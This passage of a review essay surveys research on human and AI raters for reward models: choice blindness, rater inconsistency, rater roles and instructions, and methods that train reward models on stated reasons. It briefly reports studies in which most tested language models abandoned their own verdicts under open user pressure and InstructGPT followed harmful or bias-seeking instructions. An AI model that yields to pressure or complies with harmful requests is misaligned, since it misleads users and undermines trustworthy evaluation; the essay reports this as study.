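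Training on majority choices hides the splits, so it isn't surprising that those models missed them. The models trained on all labels could in principle have learned which kinds of pair divide people. A probability of 0.66 is reasonable for a pair on which raters split two to one, but the same model gave only 0.67 to pairs on which nobody opposed the majority. Reward models that output a range of scores for each answer were better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair, as the earlier work on hidden context gave reason to hope.

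### Explanations for choices nobody made

Asking raters why they chose an answer should work better than guessing, if they know their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. People explained their choices by differences between the stockings, though there were none, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a judgement with a plausible theory of what should have influenced them, which gives the right explanation if the theory is correct.

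In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them why they had chosen the face now in front of them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect called choice blindness. In a later study of moral opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes made to their answers, and some defended the opposite of what they had first said.

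Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs taken from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

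In 21% of the swaps, the justification described the swapped-in answer on the page. In 34.5% it still fitted the answer the participant had chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either, so 91% is not the share of justifications that were invented. The page also showed only one answer at a time, which made the swap easier to miss than it would be on a form that shows both together.

The experiment shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they never made. The justifications for unnoticed swaps were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write, so a developer could not have told them apart. But nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling, so the experiment doesn't measure how many explanations are false there.

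Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu also tested fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly and falsely told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of the resistant models seem to have been checking their earlier text. When Wu had the models state their choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still almost never accepted the false claim. Open pressure worked far better on most models. When Wu told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, thirteen models gave way at a median rate of 91%.

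### What stated reasons do track

A larger study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed untampered ratings from PRISM, the public dataset behind the earlier example about South Africa's president. PRISM's 1,396 participants rated answers from up to four models to the same prompt. They then scored their favourite answer on seven qualities, such as being factual or helpful, and said how much each had mattered in choosing it. The researchers compared these statements with twelve measurable features of the text.

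The reasons participants gave closely followed their own impressions. Participants who thought an answer unusually factual were also likely to give factuality as a reason, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association between giving that reason and the matching text feature was only 0.03, but this figure should be interpreted cautiously because some of the features were crude. The one for factual content counted numbers and capitalised words, which is a poor test of whether an answer is true.

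Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the questionnaire never mentioned it. Among answers to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual. Those answers may have contained more facts or only looked more thorough, and the data can't show which. Either way, someone can sincerely report choosing an answer for its accuracy when its length helped make it seem accurate.

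Some influences are even less likely to appear in an explanation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that stress during the work may change which answers raters prefer. The paper proposes ways to test this hypothesis but reports no measurements. If it is right, few raters would give "I was upset" as their reason for preferring an answer.

Concrete requests predicted people's preferences about length better than their general priorities did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. But this written feedback hardly helped to predict individual choices. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and adding people's feedback from their other conversations raised that by 0.13 percentage points. Adding the reasons they had given in other conversations brought no detectable improvement.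 People had a median of six conversations each, so there was little data to learn from.

### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater's reason is of little use if the same person would reach a different verdict tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. In one extreme case, a PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points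 apart 17% of the time.

The paper's main result is that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points. According to an appendix, the 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves supplied about the same number of ratings, removing one would shift the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. For the classifications, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

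The researchers measured a rater's consistency by dividing the variance of their scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance of random selections of their scores. A low ratio means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme alike. But some of those prompts can be much more harmful than others, so a rater who condemns everything to do with a theme would count as consistent, while one who separates mild requests from serious ones might not. The consistent raters also gave higher harm scores, as we would expect if they were judging by theme. If so, filtering for consistency would replace one standard with another, while the developer would think it had removed noise.

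Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering improves a reward model. They also note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent even if the developer meant something else. They argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which remained among people who passed attention checks. I find the individual contradictions more convincing than the filtering result, because nobody applying a sensible standard could score the same greeting both 10 and 100.

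### Can a reason be useful if it didn't cause the verdict?

A rater might prefer a long answer because its length makes it look thorough, but say "I chose it because it was accurate". That reason misdescribes what caused the choice, but it may still show what the rater thinks should count. If the rater found out that the answer was wrong, they might well withdraw the verdict. Nisbett and Wilson's argument even supports using stated reasons this way. If people explain a choice by a theory of what should have influenced them, their explanation is evidence about their standards, which is what a developer wants to know.

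However, the rater's explanation doesn't change the label, so a reward model trained on this rater's verdicts would still learn to favour longer answers. To find and remove that influence, the developer needs to know what caused the verdict. One way to find out is to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

People's standards can also shift when they explain themselves. In follow-up studies that Wu cites, people's later choices of faces moved towards the ones the experimenters had swapped in, and secretly reversing people's answers on a political survey changed how they intended to vote. A rater may come to hold a reason they first thought of while filling in the form, but the developer can't learn from it what the rater wanted beforehand.

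When users judge answers for themselves, there is a strong case for counting the reasons they endorse on reflection, even when their own clicks conflict with those reasons. A contractor who writes "accurate" as a reason has shown that they understand the principal's instructions, but they may not have followed them.

A stated reason is weaker evidence of a rater's goal when raters with other goals would also give it. In the example of the three raters who prefer the short, accurate, cautious reply about ibuprofen, suppose the developer considers the three goals equally likely. Suppose also that 90% of accuracy raters would say they chose the reply for accuracy, but 60% of brevity raters and 60% of caution raters would say the same, because accuracy sounds like a good reason. Hearing "it's accurate" then raises the probability of the accuracy goal only from 33% to 43%. If 40% of brevity raters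 would admit to choosing the reply because it was short, and only 2% of each other group would give that reason, hearing "it's shorter" raises the probability of the brevity goal from 33% to 91%.

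## How do the instructions given to raters change the goal that is learned?

Developers can ask raters why they chose an answer, or tell them beforehand what to look for. Suppose a developer tells all three raters in the medication example to judge accuracy and ignore length. If they comply, they will compare the long, accurate answer C with the short, inaccurate answer D by the same standard, and the reward model won't have to average three different standards. Whether accuracy alone is the right standard depends on why the developer is using raters.

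### Three roles for raters

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have, and argues that developers rarely make explicit which one they intend. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, so they should answer as they think the designers would. In the second, evidence, raters know something the designers don't, so designers who ignore a surprising label may be making a mistake. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether people find a joke offensive. In the third, authority, raters settle the matter, and their decision gives the developer a reason to act on it even if the developer thinks they are wrong.

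Being hired to label answers doesn't give anyone this authority. Coyne thinks raters can have it only as a group, working like a small legislature, and only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and, probably, the developer has agreed to let them decide.

Each role has consequences for how a developer collects and uses labels.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to word the question | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
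|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' labels and with other raters' | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know", is this true? | Compare with other raters' labels | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would "most people" find this offensive? | Don't rely on agreement or the designers' labels | Share of raters on each side |
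| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't rely on agreement or the designers' labels | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters call a joke offensive. If the raters are meant to judge as the designers would, the other 40 are probably mistaken about what the designers think, and the developer can record the joke as offensive. If the ratings are evidence about a community's views, the 60% figure is the finding, and recording only the majority's answer would discard it. If the raters have authority, the developer has to ask whether the 60 may decide for the 40, which might depend on who the 40 are.

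Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role according to the kind of standard that applies. A company may decide how cheerful its chatbot sounds, so extension suits questions of style. Raters should provide evidence about facts when the question concerns medicine doses, and evidence about a community's views when it concerns offensiveness. Whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy is a matter for authority. Since "helpful" covers several of these, Coyne recommends that developers split it up and use different raters, instructions and checks for each part. Coyne leaves open who should decide how much each part counts.

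### Roles that conflict

A developer can't coherently ask raters both to extend its judgement and to exercise authority over it. Raters need independence to exercise that authority, and the developer takes it away by choosing raters who agree with the designers, training them on worked examples or overruling them when they disagree.

Combining extension with evidence usually fails too, because raters would be aiming at two standards. Coyne allows an exception when the designers themselves want raters to track something other than the designers' views. If a company wants its chatbot to say what is medically correct, it best extends its own judgement by hiring people who know medicine, even if they often disagree with the company's engineers. Authority and evidence are easier to combine. For example, we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because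 the jurors were chosen at random.

Vague instructions can unintentionally produce an incoherent mixture of standards, which Coyne calls fragmentation. Suppose a company tells raters to check that answers are harmless. One rater may apply what they take to be company policy, another their own sense of harm, and a third what they think the public would object to. The reward model then learns from all three standards, with no record of which one produced each label. Coyne adds that raters in this position may be unable to explain their dilemma, in which case asking for their reasons wouldn't reveal it.

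### OpenAI's raters and the researchers' standard

The InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", because the researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also screened applicants by how often each one agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each test. They also scored applicants' own replies to sensitive prompts, with a cutoff of 6 out of 7.

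Even here, the roles were not entirely separate. OpenAI also asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. Coyne points out that this treats the applicants as sources of evidence the researchers lacked.

Raters who passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, less than the 77.3% for a second group hired from the same suppliers without the test. Selecting people who notice sensitive content may have produced a group that finds more to disagree about. The raters still seemed to share much of their standard, since reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of them predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on.

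OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but in the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers explained that prioritizing these during training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request.

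The change matters for answers C and D. The instructions for the final evaluations count rambling as a failure of helpfulness and false information as a failure of truthfulness. They allow a rater to prefer a less truthful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine. Under that rule, a rater should choose C. A rater told to put helpfulness first has some reason to choose D because it is shorter. A sensible rater might still choose C, since false advice about medicines doesn't help anyone, but the instruction no longer requires that choice.

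The trained models behaved as the training priorities would lead us to expect. They usually followed the user's instructions even if that could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The researchers didn't train a second model on labels produced under the other priorities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' instructions.

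When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the size and density of the cannonball before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues thought it hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may have rewarded answers that sounded uncertain, which would have trained the reward model to give such answers high scores even where the answer was obvious.

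OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project as the researchers "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure". Unless they discarded the earlier labels, their data combined judgements made under different versions of the instructions. The version a rater followed is then another piece of hidden context.

### Anthropic's raters and their own judgement

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data that several later experiments used. They mostly let raters interpret both terms "as they see fit", and hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more strictly checked dataset. Coyne classes this as evidence.

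To choose raters, Anthropic's researchers identified roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the early data and assessed them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They didn't select for agreement, and when they later compared labels on about 320 pairs, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest reward model, trained on the raters' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Pooling many labels may have averaged out individual mistakes, though the researchers suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative.

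But Anthropic also gave its raters a link to a page of detailed examples. In one, a user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. Replies are marked down for asking for a fuller description of the pets, linking to a website the model couldn't have visited, or citing an invented statistic. One reply is praised for giving correct advice and suggesting a professional if serious problems arise. Anthropic's staff also discussed hard cases with the main group of raters every day. Coyne notes that these discussions mixed the researchers' judgement with the raters'. The worked examples did so more directly, so Anthropic's method was closer to OpenAI's than the stated aims of the two projects imply.

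Some of the guidance let raters choose between standards. Under one message, they could treat factual errors about important matters as harmful, "or just view confident inaccuracy as harmful". A hedged but false answer about an important matter is harmful by the first standard but not by the second. Two conscientious raters could therefore have followed this message and labelled the same answer differently.

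Other guidance didn't have the intended effect. Anthropic told raters that the model often made up web addresses and that they should be very suspicious of links. Raters still often preferred answers with links that didn't work, even though they could have discovered this by clicking. Because raters may prefer what the instructions explicitly warned against, a developer can't assume that the reward model has learned what its instructions describe.

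Raters could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, and Anthropic left out comparisons marked with the weakest preference when training the reward model. After each choice, the conversation continued from the chosen answer. Raters testing for harm had to pick the more harmful answer, so their conversations tended to get worse, and the data contained less of the good behaviour Anthropic wanted to teach. Bai and colleagues recommended that other developers have raters choose the better answer.

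### Changing the instructions in an experiment

The OpenAI and Anthropic projects differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of their instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of instructions directly in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They distinguish descriptive labelling, which collects people's own opinions, from prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply one written standard. Descriptive data suit a researcher studying what people consider hateful, while prescriptive data suit a company enforcing a policy.

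Researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group was asked whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group was asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, told to disregard their feelings, and given detailed guidelines. A control group was asked the same question as the prescriptive group, but got only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abusive and targeting a protected group or its members.

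| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected from people who assigned the labels at random in the same overall proportions, then

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

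A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement here, so the observed 74% is only about 7 percentage points above chance.

We can also infer from these figures that about 17% of labels in the guided group went to the rarer answer, compared with about 20% in each of the others. The guidelines therefore seem to have changed how consistently people picked out the same posts much more than how often they used each label.

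The control group is the most informative for a developer who writes brief instructions. People in this group were asked to apply a short definition, but they agreed with each other as little as people asked for their opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views. This gives some support to Coyne's suggestion that vague instructions partly explain why raters often disagree, though nobody asked the control group which standard they thought they were applying.

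The effect is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary sample, because the researchers chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so there was more disagreement to remove. Raters given detailed guidelines still have to use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps.

### Agreement on a narrower question

A guide can make raters more consistent without bringing them closer to what the principal wants. Suppose the three medication raters make random mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If each uses their own standard, two of them would agree about answers C and D 46% of the time on average. If a guide tells them all to judge accuracy, agreement rises to 61%. It rises by the same amount if the guide tells them all to prefer the shorter answer, but then they tend to choose the false answer.

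In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), raters agreed more often after their instructions changed, but the cause of the improvement is unclear. The researchers were building a test for models that judge answers about images, and had three experts assess each answer. In early trials, some experts flagged doubtful points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. The researchers then told the experts to report only major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as major. The share of answers on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the share of comparisons between two answers without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

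Clearer instructions may have made the experts more accurate. If three experts judge independently and each gives the right verdict with probability $p$, they are unanimous with probability $p^3+(1-p)^3$. An increase in unanimity from 0.61 to 0.75 would mean each expert's accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%.

The same increase could come from changing what the experts were asked to judge. If the only possible error in 14 of every 100 answers was a doubtful point that had divided the experts, telling them to ignore such points would make those verdicts unanimous without making anyone better at finding errors. The researchers also told experts to count major omissions, such as describing a detailed picture only as "a photo of a person", so verdicts under the old and new instructions measured different things.

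The new question may well be better for a benchmark that needs clear right answers, but it is worse for a principal who cares about what it leaves out. For example, a driver who wants to know whether their car is leaking oil has good reason to mind if a chatbot confidently says the liquid is water.

For a similar reason, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI stopped asking raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, because raters had to speculate about how someone would use it. They asked more specific questions instead, including whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Raters can answer these from the text alone, but violent content may be harmless in a novel, so the developer now has to decide when it does harm, instead of the raters.

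Checking how often raters agree can penalise the most useful ones. Bai and colleagues had raters review one another's conversations, and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to say which of the model's answers was better. If Anthropic had dismissed raters with low scores, it would have lost comparisons on hard questions.

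If raters are supposed to extend the principal's judgement, their agreement with the principal is a better test than their agreement with each other. The test should also include cases that the guide doesn't cover. Raters who understand why C is better should still choose well when the subject is a tax form, while raters who memorised a rule about medicines may not.

### Teaching raters the formula

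Even raters with the right goal can mislead a reward model if they answer a different question from the one the training method assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens when raters compare sequences of actions.

In one driving game, a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the destination is five moves away and a rater sees two clips of three moves each. In clip X, the car drives directly away from the destination and picks up a coin. In clip Y, it drives straight towards the destination.

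| | Clip X | Clip Y |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned in the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Best possible total by the end of the game | 40 | 45 |

A rater who adds up the points in each clip prefers X. Raters are usually assumed to judge this way, which is called partial return. A rater who asks how good the driving was prefers Y, because the driving in X lowered the best possible total by 5 points. This is the regret model, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one. Both raters want the same thing from the car and differ only in how they understand the comparison.

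If raters judge by regret, they choose Y about 99% of the time. Suppose the training method assumes that they judge by partial return, and fits the values of moves and coins to these choices. Both clips contain three moves, so the only difference is the coin. The method will assign a coin a value of −5 points, and the trained car will avoid coins.

When people's choices don't match the assumed formula, researchers usually look for one that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices match the formula. In one experiment they showed participants the relevant totals for each clip, in another they trained participants to apply a particular formula, and in a third they changed only the wording of the question. Showing the totals and training people both brought choices close to the intended formula. Rewording the question also helped, but its effect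 was statistically significant only for some formulas in some settings.

Showing totals isn't practical in real labelling, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the goal. Training raters is practical, but in a follow-up experiment people trained on one formula did not follow it in a new domain. The researchers thought the task may have been too tiring. For single chatbot answers the formulas give largely the same results, so the method matters more for systems that do long tasks.

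Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people express a goal without changing the goal itself. That may be harder when raters judge political answers than when they count coins, because teaching raters how to compare answers can also suggest which qualities matter. The researchers also cite studies in which people changed their labels once they believed that a system would learn from them, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm. Telling raters what their labels are for can therefore change the labels, even if the question stays the same.

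### AI judges and a shared specification

Longer instructions don't guarantee that raters will interpret them the same way, even when the raters are AI models that can read every word each time. Several AI companies publish specifications, documents describing how their models should behave, which people or models may use to judge answers. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Anthropic fellowship participants, tested how well these documents settle difficult cases.

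The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. One asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, which sets fairness against business success. The researchers compared the replies of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Three leading models at the time, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether the replies from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's specification. The judges' agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42.

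In one case, a reply pushed back on a user's request. Gemini judged that the reply complied with the specification, citing a principle that lets the model object as a conscientious employee would. Claude judged that it didn't, because the user had only asked the model to transform material the user had supplied, which the specification allows. Both judges cited real parts of the specification but disagreed about which part governed the case. A developer who used these verdicts as labels would have trained the model toward different goals depending on which judge it chose.

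In other cases, principles conflicted directly. Under OpenAI's specification, models were supposed to assume good intentions and also restrict dangerous information. If someone asks for risky information that could have a legitimate research use, refusing violates one principle and answering may violate the other. Such conflicts were common in the cases where the models' replies varied most. In those cases, all five OpenAI models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as in other cases.

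The researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, so the kappa of 0.42 doesn't measure how clear the specification is in everyday use. It also doesn't show that the document alone caused the disagreement. Coyne points out that designers supply the written principles, but the model applying them interprets the words using what it learned from its training text. The three judges came from different companies and had different training, so they may have differed on what a conscientious employee would do.

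## Can a reward model learn the reasons as well as the verdicts?

Raters often write down why they chose an answer, but the usual loss function doesn't use these reasons. Researchers have tried two ways of using them. One uses the stated reason to limit which features of an answer may explain the label. The other trains a model to write a critique before giving its verdict and rewards it when the critique matches the reasons people gave. Suppose a rater chooses the short, accurate, cautious reply about ibuprofen and writes "because it's accurate". If either method works, this reason should help the reward model choose between the long, accurate answer C and the short, inaccurate answer D, which the label alone can't do.

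### Letting the reason choose the features

In 2024 Andi Peng and colleagues proposed asking people about features directly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes their method as giving each option a list of hand-designed features. People mark the features that matter for the task, then compare the two options on each feature they marked and overall. A rater in the medication example might mark only accuracy and add that A is more accurate than B. But somebody has to write the list of features in advance, and the researchers had demonstrated the method only in limited settings.

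The newer paper replaces the list with ordinary sentences. Its method, ReCouPLe, learns in four steps to score trajectories, such as a robot arm's movements.

1. **Turn everything into vectors.** A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the rater's reason into a vector $\psi$. The trajectory's score is $\phi\cdot\theta$.
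2. **Project onto the reason.** The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

The score splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel=\phi_\parallel\cdot\theta$ and $r_\perp=\phi_\perp\cdot\theta$.

3. **Make the reason predict the label.** The Bradley-Terry loss uses only $r_\parallel$, so the part of the score that matches the reason has to account for the rater's choice.
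4. **Keep the remainder neutral.** A further term penalises the squared difference between the two trajectories' values of $r_\perp$.

For example, let $\psi=(1,0)$ and $\theta=(0.8,0.6)$, and suppose the preferred trajectory has $\phi=(3,2)$ and the other has $\phi=(1,0)$. An ordinary reward model would count the whole lead of 2.8 points. ReCouPLe counts only the 1.6 points that come from the reason, and adds a penalty of $1.2^2=1.44$, before weighting, for the other 1.2 points. A last term stops the network from putting the whole score into the direction of the reason.

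In a simplified version for the medication example, the three features are fixed and the model learns only their weights. Raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and all give accuracy as their reason. The labels alone require only $w_1+w_2+w_3=1$. With the reasons added, accuracy must account for the whole 73%, so $w_1=1$, and the other two features together must make no difference between A and B, so $w_2+w_3=0$. Weights such as $(1,5,-5)$ still satisfy both equations, but training from zero weights ends at $(1,0,0)$. The model then picks C over D 73% of the time.

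### Large cubes and red cubes

The researchers tested ReCouPLe on simulated tasks in which a robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. In each task's 1,000 comparisons, the simulated rater always preferred the trajectory that handled the larger cube and gave the cube's larger size as the reason. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still scored the right trajectory higher.

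| Reward model | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, trained on one task | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Labels only, trained on both tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Adapted version of Peng's method | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |

With the original colours, all five were at least 94% accurate, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, ReCouPLe still reached 78.3% on picking up and 94.0% on placing.

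Most of the benefit came from keeping the remainder neutral. The adapted version of Peng's method also trained the direction of the reason to predict the label, but it let other features predict the label too, and it did little better than training on labels alone. Removing the neutrality term from ReCouPLe lowered its average accuracy with swapped colours from 87% to 73%.

The network can encode any feature of a trajectory, including colour, along the direction of the reason "larger". If it had trained only on picking up, where the larger cube was always red, colour could have satisfied every term of the loss as well as size did. But the same reason accompanied red cubes in one task and blue cubes in the other, so colour alone could not explain both. In every test with swapped colours, the researchers trained ReCouPLe on at least two tasks with opposite colours. The shared reason linked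 the tasks to the same criterion, but ReCouPLe still needed data in which the larger cube was not always the same colour.

Labels alone may nearly suffice when the training tasks are varied enough. When the researchers trained on four tasks, two with large red cubes and two with large blue ones, labels alone gave an average accuracy of 86.4% with swapped colours, compared with 87.8% for ReCouPLe. The reasons helped much more when the reward model worked from camera images, where labels alone averaged 70.5% over the four tasks and ReCouPLe averaged 98.5%.

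A second experiment tested whether reasons help with a new task. The researchers trained reward models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested the models on lifting the puck with no wall. The model trained on labels alone was 54.7% accurate, barely better than guessing, while ReCouPLe was 66.3% accurate. The test used only 100 comparisons, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On pushing the puck past a wall, one of the training tasks, ReCouPLe was less accurate than the labels-only model (84.3% against 89.3%).

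A program wrote all the reasons in this experiment. It used the true reward to calculate how much each component (such as a firm grip) had contributed to the preferred trajectory's lead, and usually named one of the largest contributors. Real raters are less reliable at explaining their own choices. If they wrote "accurate" about answers that only looked accurate, the network could learn to represent apparent accuracy in the direction meant for accuracy, and the stated reason would seem to confirm the wrong goal.

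Another difficulty arises when raters give different reasons. In the medication example, suppose a third of the labels on A and B come with the reason "accurate", a third with "short" and a third with "cautious". If each reason has to explain its own labels, all three features get the same weight, and the model again scores C and D equally. The looser version of ReCouPLe is meant for data with many reasons. It requires only that the stated reason account for more of the lead than everything else does, but it still learns one shared scoring function. The developer does have a record of which standard each rater claims to have applied, so if the principal wants accuracy, the developer can train on the labels that came with that reason.

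### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model reads two answers, writes a critique and then names the better one, instead of outputting a score. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matches the human label. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a guess earns the reward about half the time. A model that finds the deciding fault in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest is right about 70% of the time, and about 43% of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

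In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as sound if its main points resembled those of the human raters. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a smaller model trained to judge answers. On a set of mathematics problems, however, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because a wrong method seldom produces the right number.

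In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model labeled both factually correct and chose the first because it was better structured. The human rater also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors. A reward model that relies on structure would choose wrongly if the errors were in the better-structured answer.

Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, which they call rationale consistency. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 break each set of explanations into three to seven separate points. The model under test judges the same two answers and lists five reasons. Another language model then gives each pair of a human reason $i$ and a model reason $j$ a score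 $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for how well they match. The consistency over $N$ comparisons is

$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s^{(k)}_{ij},$$

where $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons for comparison $k$, and $\pi$ matches each human reason to at most one model reason and each model reason to at most one human reason. This stops a single broad reason from counting several times. A reason that doesn't say where the fault is, such as "B has a better plot", scores 0.

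Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, illustrate the measure. A user asked for adverts for something called "Tips", with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and a limit of 100. Human experts preferred response B. They noted that response A left out the name "Tips", used hashtags and went over 100 characters, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both models also chose B. Of the experts' four points, o3 found three, scoring 75%, and o3-mini found none. o3-mini approved of B's emojis and of its heading, which stated that the adverts were under 100 characters, but didn't check whether they were.

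The best of 19 models available at the start of 2026, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a consistency of only about 0.4. o3 and o3-mini agreed with the human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Using a quite different model to do the matching gave nearly identical scores, with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

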